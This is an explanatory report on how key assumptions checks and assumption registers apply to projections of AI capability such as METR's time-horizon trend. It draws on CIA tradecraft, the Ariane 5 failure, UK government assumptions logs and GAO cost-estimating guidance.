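# Key assumptions checks and assumption registers for AI capability projections

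## Observed trends, assumptions and projections

A projection of AI capabilities describes what AI systems will be able to do at a later date if certain premises hold. It combines existing measurements with these premises about what will continue, stop or change. In a key assumptions check, intelligence analysts write down the premises behind a judgment and question them. Engineers, government modellers and financial forecasters keep assumption registers, tables that list each premise with its support, importance, owner and next review date. Both practices depend on distinguishing premises from measurements, which takes some care with AI.

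The most widely quoted measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's ability by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the system can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the current level at about one working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

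If an analyst extends this line to the end of 2030, it runs for 1,502 days after the update, or 13.7 doublings. Forty hours doubled 13.7 times is about 530,000 hours, or roughly 270 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

The measurements in this case stop in November 2026. The projection beyond that date assumes that the doubling continues at the same pace for four more years. The result for 2030 also depends on which pace is chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, gives three doubling times for largely the same record: 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

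| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Projected task length at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Record from 2019 | 196 days | 4 working years |
| Record from 2023 | 131 days | 57 working years |
| Rate reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 270 working years |
| Record from 2024 | 89 days | 2,400 working years |

Every row starts from the same 40 hours, but the longest projection is about 600 times the shortest because the rows extend trends from different past periods. No measurement up to November 2026 shows which period is the right one to use. It is also doubtful that the larger numbers mean anything, since nobody has timed a person on a 270-year task.

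### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure behind these figures, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each one. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

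$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off and *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. That length *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A model's time horizon can be much longer at 50% reliability than at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Anyone who needs the work to succeed four times in five has to plan with the 25-minute figure. Reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon at 50% does not mean an even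 chance of success on every two-hour task.

A time horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI system works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. The tasks have success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In follow-up work, it found that agents do substantially worse when scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

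Some assumptions are built into the measurements. The January revision of the task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The revision also raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same.

The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold step. METR's January estimates put early versions of GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early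 2025, at an hour, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch at around the time METR's fastest trend begins. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from how difficulty is measured, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, because time horizons have kept doubling quickly well beyond 30 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it moves any date on the trend line, including one in 2030, by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the stronger ones. If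 they were, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

### Assumptions, projections, forecasts and scenarios

The pattern in METR's results up to November 2026 is an observed trend. The claim that the doubling will continue is an assumption, which is a statement accepted as true in an argument without being established from the evidence offered. A key assumption is one that would change the conclusion if it were false.

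Whether an assumption is key therefore depends on the conclusion. One claim might be that by the end of 2030 AI systems will complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. The projected horizon exceeds this in every row of the table, so the choice of period is not a key assumption. The starting level is not key either, because even if it is cut by a factor of 2.3 and growth follows the slowest doubling time, the horizon still reaches about 3,500 hours. But if growth at the current pace stopped at the end of 2027, the horizon would stay at about 520 hours and the claim would be false, so continued growth is a key assumption. If the claim were instead about tasks that take a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, the choice of period would also be key, because the projection based on the 2023 record reaches that length but the one based on the 2019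 record falls far short.

A projection describes what follows if its assumptions hold. "If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 2,000 hours in 2028" is a projection, and its arithmetic remains correct even if the doubling stops before then. A forecast is what its maker expects to happen, ideally with a probability, after allowing for assumptions that may fail.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she got from an observed trend to a projection. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

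A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually without a probability. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help government departments test their policies. It describes five scenarios under three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The report states that the scenarios "are not predictions" and leaves the likelihood of each one out of scope, so treating the middle trajectory as the expected one adds a forecast that the report does not make.

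Two people can accept the same METR data and still disagree about 2030 because they differ on how likely the doubling is to continue. For example, both might think that AI is 95% likely to be able to do year-long tasks by then if the doubling continues and 20% likely if it does not. One of them gives continued doubling a probability of 90% and gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 88%. The other gives it 30% and gets about 43%.

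More data of the same kind would not necessarily show whether growth will level off, because growth that is going to level off looks exponential in its early part. METR declines to fit a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and adds that with only early data, small differences would produce wildly different ceilings. Arguments for a slowdown therefore have to rest on its likely causes. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts METR's faster trend but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a score rewards success, will by then take up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. The 3.6-month doubling reported in November shows no such slowdown so far, but the predicted period has not ended.

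Other people doubt that the trend line measures what they care about. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that other work may not have sped up similarly. METR's update gives that concern some support. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

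*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on METR's scale, estimated from a general capability index, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam discusses several objections, including that the index may be a poor measure and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Given these objections, the exact ratios deserve little weight. But most uses of the METR chart rely on the premise he attacks, that benchmark horizons carry over to ordinary work, and few state it explicitly.

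### Calibration, overconfidence and direction

Forecasts can be scored once their target date has passed. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. She is overconfident if her probabilities are more extreme than her accuracy justifies. She can also be overconfident by giving ranges that are too narrow, as when only five of her ten 80% ranges contain the true value.

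The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

Imagine ten AI tests and a forecaster, Ana, who says of each that there is a 90% chance no AI system will pass it this year. Seven tests survive the year and AI systems pass three. Her seven correct forecasts contribute 0.01 each and her three misses 0.81 each, which makes 2.50 in total and a Brier score of 0.25. Had she said 70% each time she would have scored 0.21. Had she said 50% each time, and so claimed to know nothing, she would have scored 0.25 as well, so her confidence cancelled out everything she knew. (Ten forecasts are few. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times will still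 see seven or fewer come true about 7% of the time.)

Now suppose Ben gives a 90% chance that an AI system *will* pass each of ten other tests, and AI systems pass seven of them. Ben is exactly as overconfident as Ana and has the same score, but all his misses came from expecting too much of AI, while all of hers came from expecting too little. This is directional error, which is separate from overconfidence. For instance, researchers have found overconfidence among national security officials, but we can't tell from that finding alone whether a given official expects too much of AI or too little.

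Forecasts can also err in one direction without being overconfident. By early March, Cotra's range already looked too low to her, when a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By November the reported level of about a working week was at her 80th percentile, though METR had by then added much longer tasks to its suite. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss four times in ten, so this one result does not show that hers was too narrow. But the "(again)" in her title suggests that her forecasts have repeatedly been too slow. Correcting that would require moving the whole range up rather than widening it equally at both ends.

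Some projections have also been too fast, if Naam is right. He calculates that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, implies horizons more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google, although some of that gap must come from comparing different kinds of work.

### The International AI Safety Report

Few of the people who act on AI projections can check them, so governments have turned to international scientific assessments, in which experts from many countries review existing research and report what it supports and what it leaves unresolved. The main one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. A team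 of over 30 writes it with full discretion over the content, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. The report is written for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

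Readers of AI capability estimates often see a number without the assumptions behind it. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Four months later, the Government Office for Science gave a figure of 12 hours. The larger figure covers a newer model, but it is also based on a success rate of around 50% rather than reliable completion. A minister who saw only the two figures would attribute the whole difference to progress.

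Bengio and colleagues consider three paths for AI progress to 2030 plausible. It could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short; continue at current rates; or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. An energy ministry may well know more than these researchers about how fast the grid can grow, but it can substitute its own estimate only if they state their assumption about energy separately from the evidence on what AI systems can already do.

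## How intelligence analysts run a key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts also need to state their assumptions separately from the evidence. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson distinguish secrets, which spies or satellites could uncover, from mysteries, which concern the future direction of events and the intentions of key people. A single piece of information rarely settles a mystery, so analysts have to rely heavily on assumptions. AI capabilities in 2030 are a mystery in this sense.

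### Linchpin analysis and mind-sets

The CIA first tried to improve its arguments through strict editing. Robert Gates ran the agency's analytical branch, the Directorate of Intelligence, from 1982 to 1986. He reviewed almost all of its in-depth assessments before publication and sent many back for inconsistency or poorly supported judgments. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, tells this history in his introduction to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He writes that analysts quickly paid more attention to the support for their judgments, but the longer-term benefits were limited because they had no guidelines for meeting Gates's standard.

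Douglas MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, supplied a method called linchpin analysis. He used "drivers" for the uncertain factors most likely to decide an outcome, and "linchpins" for the assumptions about those drivers that an argument depends on. In a hypothetical example from *Notes on Analytic Tradecraft*, which the CIA issued between 1995 and 1997, the driver is the loyalty of a country's military, and the linchpin is that the military will probably go on supporting the government. The conclusion is that opposition forces are unlikely to threaten the government seriously over the next year. An analyst can pick the right driver and still be wrong about the linchpin, so she has to defend the linchpin with evidence. In the projection from METR's data to 2030, the growth rate of the time horizon would be a driver, and the premise that it stays constant would be a linchpin.

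Davis, in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* (1995), set out the method as four checkpoints to pass before drafting. Analysts identify the main uncertain factors, decide on their working assumptions about them (the "linchpins"), and gather findings and reasoning to defend those assumptions. Then they work out what would signal that a linchpin was unreliable and what could suddenly reverse the expected course of events. Davis reserved the term "fortune-telling" for judgments without adequate explanation or defence. Readers of such judgments can't tell whether the analyst reasoned carefully.

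Some officials want a prediction without the argument. Davis advised analysts to give them an "If, Then Projection" instead, which explains what is driving events and makes clear that the prediction depends on the linchpins. On its own, this can be too cautious. For example, in one model sentence from the CIA's notes, Fidel Castro is unlikely to lose power within six months unless his security forces mishandle disturbances and trigger prolonged riots. Readers still have to guess how likely the mishandling is. For important judgments, the notes also recommend giving rough odds, in this case less than one in five.

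MacEachin ordered workshops for managers on linchpin analysis. He also had the new standards taught in a course called Tradecraft 2000, which nearly all of the Directorate's managers and analysts attended in 1996 and 1997.

Richards Heuer, also of the CIA, explained why analysts needed a procedure. He used "mind-set" to mean the experience and expectations through which a person interprets new information. Nobody can work without one, and mind-sets help analysts finish reports on time. But when events take an unexpected turn, an experienced specialist may be among the last to see it. Heuer argued that awareness of such biases does little by itself, and that analysts need techniques that change how they work. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he observed that when analysis turns out to be wrong, the cause is often a key assumption that nobody challenged.

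### The Iraq failure and Directive 203

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's "continuing programs" for weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded in 2003, and the search for the weapons was fruitless. The commission that investigated the failure found that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". A better list of assumptions would not have fixed unreliable sources, though. RAND, a research organisation, quotes the commission's verdict but adds that what the agencies collected and how reliable their sources were also mattered.

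The failure also raises doubts about linchpin analysis, since Tradecraft 2000 had reached nearly the whole Directorate five or six years earlier. The agencies nevertheless responded with more training and more formal standards. In May 2004 the CIA pulled its analysts and their managers from their normal work for mandatory half-day sessions on basic tradecraft. The booklet that followed, *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), called for "rigorous testing of assumptions" and warned against keeping a line of reasoning just because it had been reliable before.

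Later that year Congress required evaluations of the analytic quality of intelligence reports. According to the National Intelligence University, Intelligence Community Directive 203 made this requirement a common standard in 2007. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should clearly distinguish both from the underlying information. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would alter the judgment.

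Suppose an analyst has written that the army is loyal and the government is therefore safe. To meet the standard, she would have to separate her evidence, assumption and judgment. She might report that senior officers have publicly backed the president, state her assumption that their troops will follow them, and judge that the government will probably survive the year. She would add that her judgment no longer holds if the troops refuse orders.

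The directive covers what a finished report should contain but leaves the choice of technique to the analyst, so it does not require a key assumptions check. An analyst could satisfy much of it by adding a paragraph of assumptions after reaching a conclusion.

The key assumptions check is the first of 12 techniques in the March 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The primer is older than that edition, because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had already published a companion to it in 2008, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer*. The companion largely avoids repeating the CIA's techniques and does not include a key assumptions check. It covers more basic skills, such as checking sources and drawing timelines.

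### Running the check

*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, gives the procedure in four steps. The steps are easiest to follow when applied to the CIA's hypothetical country, although most of the premises below are only illustrations.

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it. Here it is that opposition forces are unlikely to threaten the government seriously over the next year.
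2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgment to hold. The draft states that the military will stay loyal. It probably leaves unstated that junior officers will obey senior ones, that the army could put down a revolt if it tried, and that no neighbour will arm the opposition.
3. Challenge each premise. Why must it be true, and would it be true under all conditions? The CIA's notes suggest going back to evidence that analysts set aside on the way to their conclusion, such as signs of discontent among junior officers.
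4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and note what information would undermine each one.

The results of the fourth step can serve as signposts. For a government's stability, the CIA's notes suggest coup plotting and capital flight as signs that events are departing from the expected course. The notes separately cover triggers, such as a crop failure or a mishandled natural disaster. These could set off a crisis without much warning, so an analyst who watches only for gradual change may miss it.

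During the third step, the group puts five questions to each premise:

- How confident are we that it is correct, and why?
- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
- Is it a settled fact, or really a key uncertainty?
- Might it have been true in the past but be less true now?
- If it is wrong, would the judgment change significantly?

The question about the past matters most for trends such as METR's, because a long record can make a premise look like a fact. The last question tests whether an assumption is key. If the government would survive even if the opposition got weapons from abroad, the analysts can drop the premise about neighbours and spend their time on the junior officers.

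Later versions of the technique add a sorting step. A wiki guide also titled *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, has the group mark each premise as supported, uncertain or unsupported. In *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, an online catalogue entry, the middle category is "supported with caveats", and unsupported premises stay on the list as key uncertainties. Keeping them is sensible because an unsupported premise may well be true. For example, if nobody has reported on the mood of junior officers, the analysts have reason to ask for reports but not to conclude that a mutiny is coming.

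The guide based on Beebe and Pherson recommends including outsiders in the group and writing the list of assumptions on a whiteboard. Outsiders help because colleagues who have followed a country together for years may share a mind-set, and a premise they all hold can seem too obvious to mention. The check is most useful at the start of a project, when changing direction is still easy. Analysts can also run it before they finalise a judgment, when they revisit an old assessment, or when a group has worked on one issue for so long that its views may have hardened.

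### The Washington sniper

The primer's example is a criminal investigation. In October 2002 a sniper began shooting people, apparently at random, in the suburbs of Washington, and killed five within 16 hours. Investigators assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The primer breaks this profile into five premises and assesses each one.

| Premise | Assessment |
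|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others carries some risk |
| He has military training | Possible, but not enough to exclude untrained suspects |
| He drives a white van | A credible witness, but more than 70,000 white vans registered in the suburbs |

Three of the five premises were false: the sniper was a Black man, he had an accomplice, and they drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

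None of the five looks foolish in the table. The trouble comes from using them together as a filter, since a suspect has to match all of them. Suppose a detective had given 90% to each of the first two premises, 70% to the third and 50% to each of the others. If the premises were independent, the chance that the whole profile was right would have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14%. (They are not quite independent. Most people with military training are men, for instance, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

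The area had so many white vans that one could easily have been near a shooting by chance. The investigators could therefore have been wrong about who was in the van even if a credible witness was right about seeing it.

At best, a check would have stopped investigators from dismissing leads that did not fit the profile. It would not have pointed them to a blue Caprice. These premises are also much easier to rate sensibly after an arrest than during a manhunt, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works.

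### Related techniques

Analysis of competing hypotheses starts from several possible explanations, whereas the key assumptions check starts from one judgment. Analysts list the hypotheses and evidence in a table, mark each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each hypothesis, and try to eliminate hypotheses. The primer applies this method to the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, using four hypotheses about what kind of group was responsible.

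A devil's advocate builds the best possible case against a single, strongly held view and argues for one alternative. Analysts running a key assumptions check instead review all the premises and may keep every one.

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan or judgment has already failed and explains how that happened. Psychologists have also studied this technique in experiments. The CIA's notes describe a similar technique called "Thinking Backwards". In one example, analysts suppose that revolutionary violence has undermined Castro's government, then work out who would have had to do what, and when. This may reveal assumptions that analysts would miss if asked to list them directly.

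### Where the check breaks down

A group can only test the assumptions that somebody lists. Heuer stressed that people have no conscious experience of most of what happens in their minds, so analysts may be unable to write down what they take for granted.

Sometimes the question itself contains an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question. An analyst checking her answer to it might test assumptions about storage sites and smuggling routes without ever listing the assumption that the weapons existed.

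*A Tradecraft Primer* lists strategic assumptions that went unchallenged, including that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would not cross the Yalu River into Korea in 1950, and that India would not test a nuclear weapon in 1998. Each is easy to identify and question in hindsight, but the list contains only assumptions that failed. Analysts must also have relied on many assumptions that held, some of which would have looked just as doubtful under challenge. The list therefore cannot show how often a challenge would have led to a better judgment.

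A list of assumptions can also be too long to use. The online summary of the technique describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to extract assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers. He got about 30, of "varying quality". GPT-4 had processed the report in pieces, so it often missed supporting evidence elsewhere in the text. Newer models can process a whole report at once and should miss less of this evidence, but asking five questions about each of 30 assumptions still means 150 questions. A group that works through them in order may run out of time before it reaches the assumption that matters. To find it faster, the CIA's notes suggest asking what would have to change for the analysts to change their minds about the outcome.

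Analysts can also run the check as a formality. Davis warned in 1995 that linchpin analysis was "not an end in itself". The risk of empty compliance grows once an organisation expects a list of assumptions in every report, because an analyst who has already finished her draft can meet that expectation by listing a few safe premises and marking them all as supported.

Such a check may be worse than none if it makes the analyst more confident but no more accurate. The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that the more techniques they used, the more confidence they would have in their assessments. But RAND, in a pilot review of intelligence products, noted that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques were improving their analysis.

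## Assumption registers in engineering, government modelling and finance

A key assumptions check usually ends when the meeting does. Afterwards, the list may survive only in somebody's notes, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the assumptions still hold. An assumption register is a list that people keep using. Every entry has the same format, so a missing source shows up as an empty cell. Each entry also has an accountable owner, a rating, a next review date and a history of changes.

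A register's history of changes matters because a change in measurement can look like a change in capability. When METR revised its tasks in January, for example, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, which could be mistaken for two months of progress at the current pace of doubling. A forecaster who has recorded both figures and the reason for the change will avoid this mistake, as will a colleague who takes over her work.

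### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function of the software aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature.

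The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a different early trajectory, with much higher horizontal speeds, so the number grew too large and the unit shut itself down. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

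The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that each of the three either could not physically get large enough to cause it or had a wide safety margin. The project partners jointly agreed to this, and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. The board found no direct reference in the source code to the reasons for the decision, and concluded that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers.

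### What goes into an entry

The UK government's standard remedy for unstated assumptions is the assumptions log. The *AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to quality assurance, describes this as a register of assumptions that somebody has assessed for risk and signed off. The log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record when and why it was made, who made it and who approved it. In the guide, "should" means that analysts either comply or explain why they did not.

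A draft template from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lists fields for recording an assumption. The table below uses most of them, and adds an owner and a history, for the assumption that led to the loss of Ariane 5. The entry is invented, since the inquiry board reported no such register.

| Field | Possible entry for Ariane 5 |
|---|---|
| Identifier and location | A-17, alignment software, conversion of horizontal bias |
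| Assumption in plain English | Horizontal bias will never exceed what a 16-bit integer can hold |
| Value and range | Limit of 32,767; highest value expected on Ariane 5's trajectory: *not calculated* |
| Basis | Wide safety margin on Ariane 4 |
| What depends on it | Both the active and the back-up unit, and so all guidance |
| Owner and outside reviewer | A named engineer; a named expert from another organisation |
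| Quality of the evidence | Good for Ariane 4, poor for Ariane 5 |
| Impact if wrong | Loss of the rocket |
| Next review | Before use on any other rocket |
| History | Left unprotected to limit the computer's workload |

Most of these cells would not have prevented the loss of the rocket, because the partners had already approved the decision and could have approved the entry too. The exception is the empty value in the third row, which might have made someone stop. The board similarly wrote that declaring the system's operating limits would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

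A realistic test would have exposed it as well. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the project had planned to include the real units in its full-system simulations but dropped this in 1992. The board accepted the technical reasons but saw a definite risk in trusting critical equipment just because it had worked on Ariane 4. The European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised better tests and a better flow of information about how each piece of equipment behaves and how the rocket will use it.

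The template has a field for the date of the next review, but a date would have done little here, because the new rocket that made the assumption false could have arrived at any time. An entry therefore also needs to name an event that triggers a review. For a projection from METR's data, such events would include a revised set of tasks or a new way of training models.

Forecasters often have to make assumptions they cannot support, and those are the entries readers most need to see. The template's guidance therefore goes too far when it describes assumptions without evidence as "of little use".

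### Red, amber and green ratings

Assumptions in a long register need to be prioritised. Many UK government logs do this with two red, amber or green ratings for each assumption, one for the evidence behind it and one for its effect on the result. The definitions below follow a template titled *Assumptions and caveats log*.

| Rating | Quality | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reliable and well understood, at best resting on recent, validated data | Changing it has little or no effect on the result |
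| Amber | Some evidence, such as a good source that is a few years old | Changing it has a relevant but not critical effect |
| Red | Little evidence, perhaps only an opinion | Changing it would alter the result drastically |

Entries with two reds come first because an assumption does damage only if it is wrong and the result depends on it. Suppose a planner forecasts that data centres in her region will need 1,000 megawatts in 2030. Her guess at how many will open could be 40% out, which would move the result by 400 megawatts. Her figure for the power each server hall draws has just as strong an influence, but it comes from recent meter readings and is at most 2% out, or about 20 megawatts. Her guess that offices and lighting will take 50 megawatts could also be 40% out, but that would move the result by only 20 megawatts. A week's work on the first assumption could therefore improve the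 forecast far more than a week on either of the others.

The Government Analysis Function applies similar reasoning to errors in analysis, using a matrix that combines the likelihood of an error with its effect. Analysts can rarely do much about the effect, because it depends on the decision others make, but they can make an error less likely by checking more. If the risk is still high, they can drop the work, pass the risk to somebody else, or make sure that whoever commissioned the analysis fully understands the risk.

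The quality rating can mislead when the assumption is about a trend. There is much less evidence that the time horizon will keep doubling every 3.6 months than that it has been doubling at that pace. An analyst might well mark the assumption green anyway, because METR's measurements are recent and many people have checked them. The analyst should rate the extrapolation from those measurements, which in this case probably deserves amber or red. The Ariane engineers' reasoning had the same gap, since years of successful flights gave them little evidence about a different trajectory.

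People also tend to rate their own assumptions too favourably. UK guidance tries to deal with this by dividing the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. One person may hold several of these roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

### Ground rules and assumptions in cost estimates

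The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has a comparable procedure for estimating what a ship or a computer system will cost. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) has 12 steps, and the fifth is to identify ground rules and assumptions. A ground rule is a condition given to the estimator, for example that the Navy will buy 12 submarines. Where no ground rule exists, the estimator must make an assumption, which GAO defines as a judgment treated as true without firm proof.

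The distinction is also useful for AI forecasts. If a client asks for a projection with no new regulation, that condition is a ground rule. The forecaster does not have to defend it but must state it beside the result, because readers may otherwise think she expects no new regulation.

In the part of the guide titled *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis*, GAO recommends keeping all assumptions in one place and making them specific enough to measure. "Transaction volumes will grow greatly" is too vague to test. If the assumption is instead 500,000 transactions a month, growing by 5% a year, an estimator can compare it with the records and recalculate the cost with growth of 3% or 10%.

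The Navy put a number on an assumption in its plan for the Columbia class of submarines, so outsiders could dispute that number instead of the Navy's general competence. It assumed that building the first boat would take 12 million hours of direct labour, 17% less than the first Virginia class submarine had needed after adjusting for weight. GAO found that the efficiencies behind this figure were either unsubstantiated or unprecedented, and judged the $115 billion estimate for the class unreliable. The Congressional Budget Office also disagreed with the Navy, and thought a reduction of 8% over the whole class more likely than the Navy's 19%.

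GAO's auditors also look for assumptions when they grade an estimate. In *Look at Recent GAO Audits*, Leotta (2025) lists documented ground rules and assumptions among the criteria for a comprehensive estimate, and sensitivity analysis among those for a credible one. However, GAO reports in *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance* that a 2010 US Department of Energy order required only one of the 12 steps and did not require the step on assumptions.

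GAO tells estimators to distrust optimistic technology forecasts, because people who want a programme to go ahead tend to underestimate its technical difficulties. This advice is sensible for submarines but needs care when applied to AI. AI companies have a similar interest in promising rapid progress, but Cotra had nothing to sell and her forecasts have repeatedly been too slow. A reviewer who always adjusted AI projections towards slower progress would have made hers less accurate.

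### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed a different method for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc had made this look unwise. The five-step method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and works backwards to the assumptions it depends on.

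1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly should the assumption prove false. In his 2002 book of the same title, Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing".
2. Find out which of them are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the period of the plan.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
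4. Define shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for its failure.

Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging actions with the example of a car that has been giving trouble before an important dinner. Taking the car to be repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in Army doctrine by reading the documents and interviewing the people who had drafted them. The drafters had stated 15 and left eight implicit. Of the examples that RAND published, only the implicit ones turned out to be arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would work effectively in battle. *Module 2*, a training course from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, gives a civilian example. Analysts predicted many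 job openings as the baby boomers aged because they assumed, without questioning it, that boomers would retire in their early sixties, but many did not.

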